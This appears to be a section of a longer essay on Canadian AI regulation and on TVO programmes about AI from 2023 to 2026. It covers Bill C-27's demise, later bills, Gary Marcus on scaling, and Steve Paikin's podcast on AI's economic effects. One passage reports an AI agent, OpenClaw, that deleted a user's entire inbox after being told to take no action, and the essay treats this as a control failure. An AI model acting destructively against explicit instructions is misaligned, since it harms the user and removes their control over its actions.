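### What Canada did

Ottawa was already trying to regulate AI when the panel met, though nobody in Rotman's condensed transcript mentions it. The government had tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 (Attard-Frost, 2025, *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*). It was part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new consumer privacy law. According to the law firm Fasken (2025), the act would have created a framework for regulating AI systems in commercial use. The Canadian Bar Association's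 *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* mentions transparency and record-keeping duties for developers. The act was broader than Domingos wanted, since it covered AI across the economy rather than one application at a time. It also fell short of Hadfield's register, because keeping records is a weaker duty than filing them with the government.

Hadfield took her proposal to the House of Commons industry committee. In her evidence, which openparliament.ca reproduces, she said the register would be a starting point, because governments could not see what companies were building. She added that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had partly adopted the idea. The order required developers to notify the government when they trained a model above a certain size, and to share the results of some safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

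Bill C-27 died the same month. Parliament was prorogued on 6 January, which closed the session and ended the committee's clause-by-clause review of the bill, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains. By October the government was planning to bring back the privacy half of the bill, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC Submission to ISED consultation on a renewed AI strategy* (2025). Canada still had a voluntary code of conduct on generative AI, which gives developers of large models guidance on managing risks.

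In 2024, Ontario passed its own law on AI in the public sector, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a 2026 discussion paper from the federal innovation department (ISED), says the act provides for accountability frameworks for public bodies' use of AI. Another Ontario law, the Working for Workers Four Act, requires employers under provincial jurisdiction to disclose their use of AI in hiring, one of the examples Hadfield had given Paikin. Both laws regulate particular uses of AI, as Domingos recommended, and neither requires a company such as OpenAI to tell Ontario what it has built.

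In June 2026, the federal government introduced two bills and a national strategy. Bill C-36 would reform privacy law, and Bill C-34 would put duties on social media services and chatbots, mainly to protect children. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises a certification programme for trustworthy products and more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is to evaluate AI models. These evaluations are the nearest Canadian equivalent of Harris's outside audits. But the strategy's safety chapter describes working with the leading AI companies and does not propose a power to make them submit to testing.

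In July the government opened a consultation on AI transparency. Two of its five topics come close to what Hadfield wanted: better information about how companies develop AI systems and what those systems can do, and ways to track AI agents. Hadfield now proposes a register for agents too, so that anyone whom an agent harms or cheats can find a person or company to sue. But ISED had not decided whether to act, and Hemmadi (2026) noted in *Ottawa wants the public's input on AI transparency rules* that the department was not yet suggesting specific measures.

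The consultation closed on 22 September. In the submission *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, University of Ottawa law professor Geist (2026) asks for a law that would make AI companies publish their safety policies. Under Hadfield's plan, by contrast, the government would learn more but the public would not. Geist also expects that Bill C-36 will not make automated decisions more transparent before 2030.

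The government has meanwhile called for international oversight. Canada was one of 20 countries that asked for stronger oversight of AI during the UN General Assembly in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). On 3 December, AI minister Evan Solomon said the world needed a global AI safety board very soon, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*.

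More than three years after the panel, Canada has nothing like the register Hadfield proposed. No federal law requires developers of the largest models to tell the government what they have built, how they trained it or what dangers they have found. Hadfield notes that China requires registration for both algorithms and chatbots. China's system goes further than her proposal, since a 2024 draft standard for licensing models would also require a chatbot to answer a set share of official test questions "correctly".

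## Programmes on hype and Canada's position, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Paikin asked whether people needed to slow down on AI. Within a year, guests on *The Agenda* were discussing whether AI had slowed down on its own and whether Canada was adopting it too slowly. Web searches found no interview with Hinton or Bengio on the programme from 2023 on.

Paikin may not have hosted all the later programmes on AI. TVO's descriptions name him as the interviewer only for a conversation about American politics. Colleagues sometimes filled in for him, as the reporter Jeyan Jeganathan did for a panel in June 2025.

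### Has AI hit a wall?

Gary Marcus, emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, appeared in April 2024 to challenge the hype about AI. In its podcast listing, TVO noted the promise that AI would improve exponentially after ChatGPT and asked whether the gains were beginning to level off. The question was fair at the time, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 thirteen months earlier and, although rivals had caught up with it, nobody had released a model that was plainly a generation better.

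Marcus had been making this case for two years. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in a 2022 essay called "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall". The essay argued that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, would not lead to artificial general intelligence. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured the effects of scaling in 2020. They found that a language model's error in predicting text, L, fell slowly as the computing used to train it, C, increased:

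L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by the same proportion, so in this sense the returns were diminishing from the start. But the real disagreement between Marcus and the enthusiasts was over how much more useful a model becomes when its error falls by that much, which the formula does not measure.

Marcus expected less because he thinks language models lack one of the two kinds of thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in people. He compares the models to System One, which is fast and reflexive. Classical, rule-based AI is closer to System Two, which is slower and deliberate. Marcus wants engineers to combine the two, though he doubts that this would be enough to make a system that can observe something and work out how it functions. This is a version of the old dispute between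 supporters of symbolic AI and supporters of neural networks, which Hinton's side, neural networks, seemed to have won.

AI in general kept improving after April 2024, and a viewer who concluded then that it had hit a wall would have been wrong within months. From September 2024, OpenAI and then its competitors released models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics.

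Marcus's narrower claim, that scaling alone will not produce artificial general intelligence, is harder to judge, and he still holds it. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), a conference interview, he argues that pure language models will not achieve this without symbolic techniques. He adds that the big AI companies have quietly begun using such techniques, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, while still saying publicly that scaling will be enough. World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a conversation between Marcus and the physicist Brian Greene, also covers what Marcus sees as the quiet abandonment of the "just scale it" hypothesis.

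He has a point, because when a model writes a program and runs it, or sends a proof to a proof checker, exact symbolic software does part of the work. But a neural network still generates the program or proof, an ability it gained through very large-scale training. Both sides can therefore cite the same systems as evidence.

The dispute matters to Harris's 2023 argument, which assumed that companies would reach human-level AI by scaling up existing techniques. If scaling had stalled, the danger he described would have been further away. But if companies reach human-level AI by combining methods, the danger is much the same, because power-seeking does not depend on how a system works inside. Marcus doubted AI's abilities but was still concerned about its effects, and had signed the pause letter.

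### Canada's position

The other programme that April, "Is Canada Falling Behind in AI?", followed a federal announcement of $2.4 billion for AI. About $2 billion was for computing power, and $50 million, or roughly 2 per cent of the total, was for the new Canadian AI Safety Institute. Podchaser, a podcast directory, listed the programme alongside the Marcus interview by 25 April.

The government said the spending would secure Canada's AI advantage. In its listing, TVO asked whether Canada had an advantage to secure, whether its companies were doing enough to embrace AI, and whether embracing it too quickly had a downside. Only the last question resembles the May 2023 panel's discussion.

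The guests were better placed to answer the first two questions. Ajay Agrawal held a chair in entrepreneurship at the Rotman School of Management and was affiliated with the Vector Institute. Krista Jones was chief delivery officer at the MaRS Discovery District, an innovation hub in Toronto, and Kristina McElheran was an assistant professor of strategic management at the University of Toronto. The hour also included an interview about caring for ageing parents and a panel on the decline of entrepreneurship in Canada.

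Worry about falling behind on AI does not always conflict with worry about going too fast. A hospital that adopts a good scheduling program does nothing to hasten the superhuman AI that Harris feared, and a government can encourage such uses while closely monitoring the largest models. The conflict is sharper when a country wants to build the most powerful systems itself, because every safety rule then seems to put it at a disadvantage against its competitors.

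When the Vector Institute opened in 2017, Ontario was worried about losing its researchers to California. By 2024 there was also concern that companies were not using the researchers' inventions. These worries were still shaping federal policy in October 2025, when Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, was leading a "30-day sprint" towards a national strategy. The aim was to use AI to boost the Canadian economy, according to Front Burner's *Canada’s bet on an AI boom* (2025).

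### Borders, elections and the arts

Other programmes dealt with existing uses of AI. TVO's *How Artificial Intelligence is Watching Borders* featured Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist who had written *The Walls Have Eyes*, a book about migration and AI. She argued that governments were turning to AI to secure their borders as war and climate change displaced more people, and that this was harming people profoundly.

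Domingos thought governments should regulate specific applications of AI, and border surveillance is one. But here the government is also the user, so it would have to restrain itself. A more accurate system might misidentify fewer people, but it would also make it easier for a government to find refugees it wanted to turn back.

Paikin interviewed Cory Alpert, an American political consultant who was researching AI and democracy for a doctorate at the University of Melbourne. They discussed AI in American politics during an election year that The Agenda described as "already tumultuous". In a shorter segment, Valentine Goddard, founder of the AI Impact Alliance, answered a Grade 10 student's question about how AI might affect the creative arts.

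Existential risk does not come up in TVO's descriptions of any of these programmes. Like the 2012 segment on drones, the programmes dealt mainly with how people use machines. That is reasonable for a general audience, since border surveillance and election campaigns affect people now. But the case for worrying about superintelligence had not weakened since May 2023, and AI progress since then had made it more pressing.

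### The end of The Agenda

*The Agenda* ended on 27 June 2025, with Paikin's father as its last guest. Its producers spent much of the final month on retrospectives. The Rundown, a podcast feed that still carries the last episodes, lists retrospectives on inequality, the financial crisis, Indigenous relations, climate change, world affairs and medicine, and none of the descriptions mentions AI.

The retrospective most relevant to AI was "If We Had a Choice, Would We Invent Social Media Again?", posted on 24 June. Its guests included Cory Doctorow, who had sat on Paikin's robotics panel in 2009. In its description, TVO recalled that many people in 2011 thought social media was helping to spread democracy in the Middle East, and asked whether it had done more harm than good. Paikin had asked his 2023 panel why people should not simply use AI and learn its effects as they went. People had taken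 that approach with social media, and two decades later they were still arguing about whether it had been worth it.

In March 2026 TVO launched *The Rundown*, a current affairs programme hosted by Jeganathan.

### Paikin on AI after The Agenda

Paikin moved to his own show, *The Paikin Podcast*, which had begun regular political panels by July 2025. The topics in the descriptions of about 40 episodes from 25 September 2025 to 9 March 2026 include federal politics, Donald Trump, Ukraine and Iran, but none presents AI as the topic. The closest to it was a Christmas Day episode in which Dan Dunsky, who had devised *The Agenda*, talked with the political scientist Janice Stein about how digital media confuse people.

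Paikin discussed AI most fully in this period as guest host of *Comms In Question*, a podcast made by the communications firm Curious Public. The episode, *AI is here to stay*, probably dates from the spring of 2026, since the guests mentioned February's job figures and a national AI strategy that was still to come. The guests were Liban Abokor, whose company Reimagine LABS helps charities use AI; Angela Adam, a senior vice-president at the data centre company eStruxture; and Jordan Ray, who works for Curious Public. All three had a professional interest in people adopting AI, and Adam began by thanking Ray's firm for helping her company work out its message.

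Paikin started with the economy, citing figures from the consultancy McKinsey that showed Canadian productivity falling from 90 per cent of the American level in 2010 to 75 per cent in 2025. He asked whether AI would help. Ray said it greatly increases what an expert can produce but works poorly for people who rely on it to be the expert. He uses it to find themes in interview transcripts, and a colleague then checks which ones it made up. He also said Canadians had taken up AI quickly as individuals but their companies were slow to invest, which is one answer to the question TVO asked in 2024.

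Abokor said that the director of AI alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI do what people intend, had asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive, keep or delete, and to take no action. By his account, it deleted the whole inbox. He called this a governance gap and "not a technology failure". But the agent did not follow a clear instruction, which is a problem of control, so it was surely a technology failure as well. A company policy on approved tools could have kept OpenClaw away from the inbox, but it could not have made the agent follow instructions.

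Paikin asked Abokor what someone should do after losing every email, and Abokor answered with a joke and some sensible advice about backups. Paikin did not ask why an agent would ignore its instructions. He also left some numbers unchallenged, as he had with Harris's survey in 2023. Abokor said that three in four employees used AI in unsanctioned ways, then cited an IBM report that a quarter used tools their employer had not supplied. Paikin asked what "unsanctioned" meant but not how to reconcile the two figures.

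Paikin said that generating one AI image uses as much electricity as charging a phone. The comparison comes from measurements by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues in 2023. It described the least efficient image generator they tested, so it is a poor guide to a typical image. Paikin asked Abokor about energy use, but Abokor talked about jobs instead. He did not ask Adam, whose company runs data centres.

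Paikin was more persistent about work. Abokor described a paralegal in Halifax, whom he called Penny, who had been in her job for fifteen years. Her firm now has a tool that is learning to do what she does, and the firm will not hire a replacement when she retires. Paikin asked him to confirm that the firm was keeping her on although AI could already do her work, and Abokor did. Losses of this kind are easy to miss because nobody is dismissed, and a young person who might have had the job never sees it advertised.

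Abokor then said, citing MIT research, that AI could already replace 12 per cent of American jobs, and asked what would become of 30 million unemployed people. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so 12 per cent would be about 19 million. Paikin asked Ray whether anyone had thought through mass unemployment that "could be cataclysmic". Ray compared AI to the early years of social media and said nobody knew where it would lead.

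Paikin came closest to the subject of his 2023 panel when he asked Adam whether people were "creating the tools for our own redundancy and demise". He said he was not smart enough to know. Adam did not think so. Her first reason was "I don't want to believe that", and she went on to say that AI can copy an artist's style but cannot supply lived experience or intent. This may be true of art, but it addresses only the question of redundancy, because a machine does not need lived experience to be dangerous. Paikin agreed with her about art and did not return to the question of demise.

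Ray offered a more technical reassurance, saying that AI tools only predict what is likely to come next from what has come before, and so cannot create anything new. The premise fairly describes how a language model begins its training, but the conclusion does not follow. A model that has learned the patterns of valid argument can combine them into an argument nobody has made before, as the new mathematical proofs of 2026 show.

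Abokor thought most people would not care whether a person or a computer had made a picture. Paikin hoped he was wrong, and pointed to a picture of Queen's Park on his wall by an artist he knew. In closing, Abokor warned that pollsters were starting to ask AI models how a given kind of voter would feel about a policy, instead of asking voters. As his own example of the damage to public debate, Paikin said someone had sent him a speech earlier that day in which Bill Clinton defended Canada's position on tariffs, and he had to write back that it was fake.
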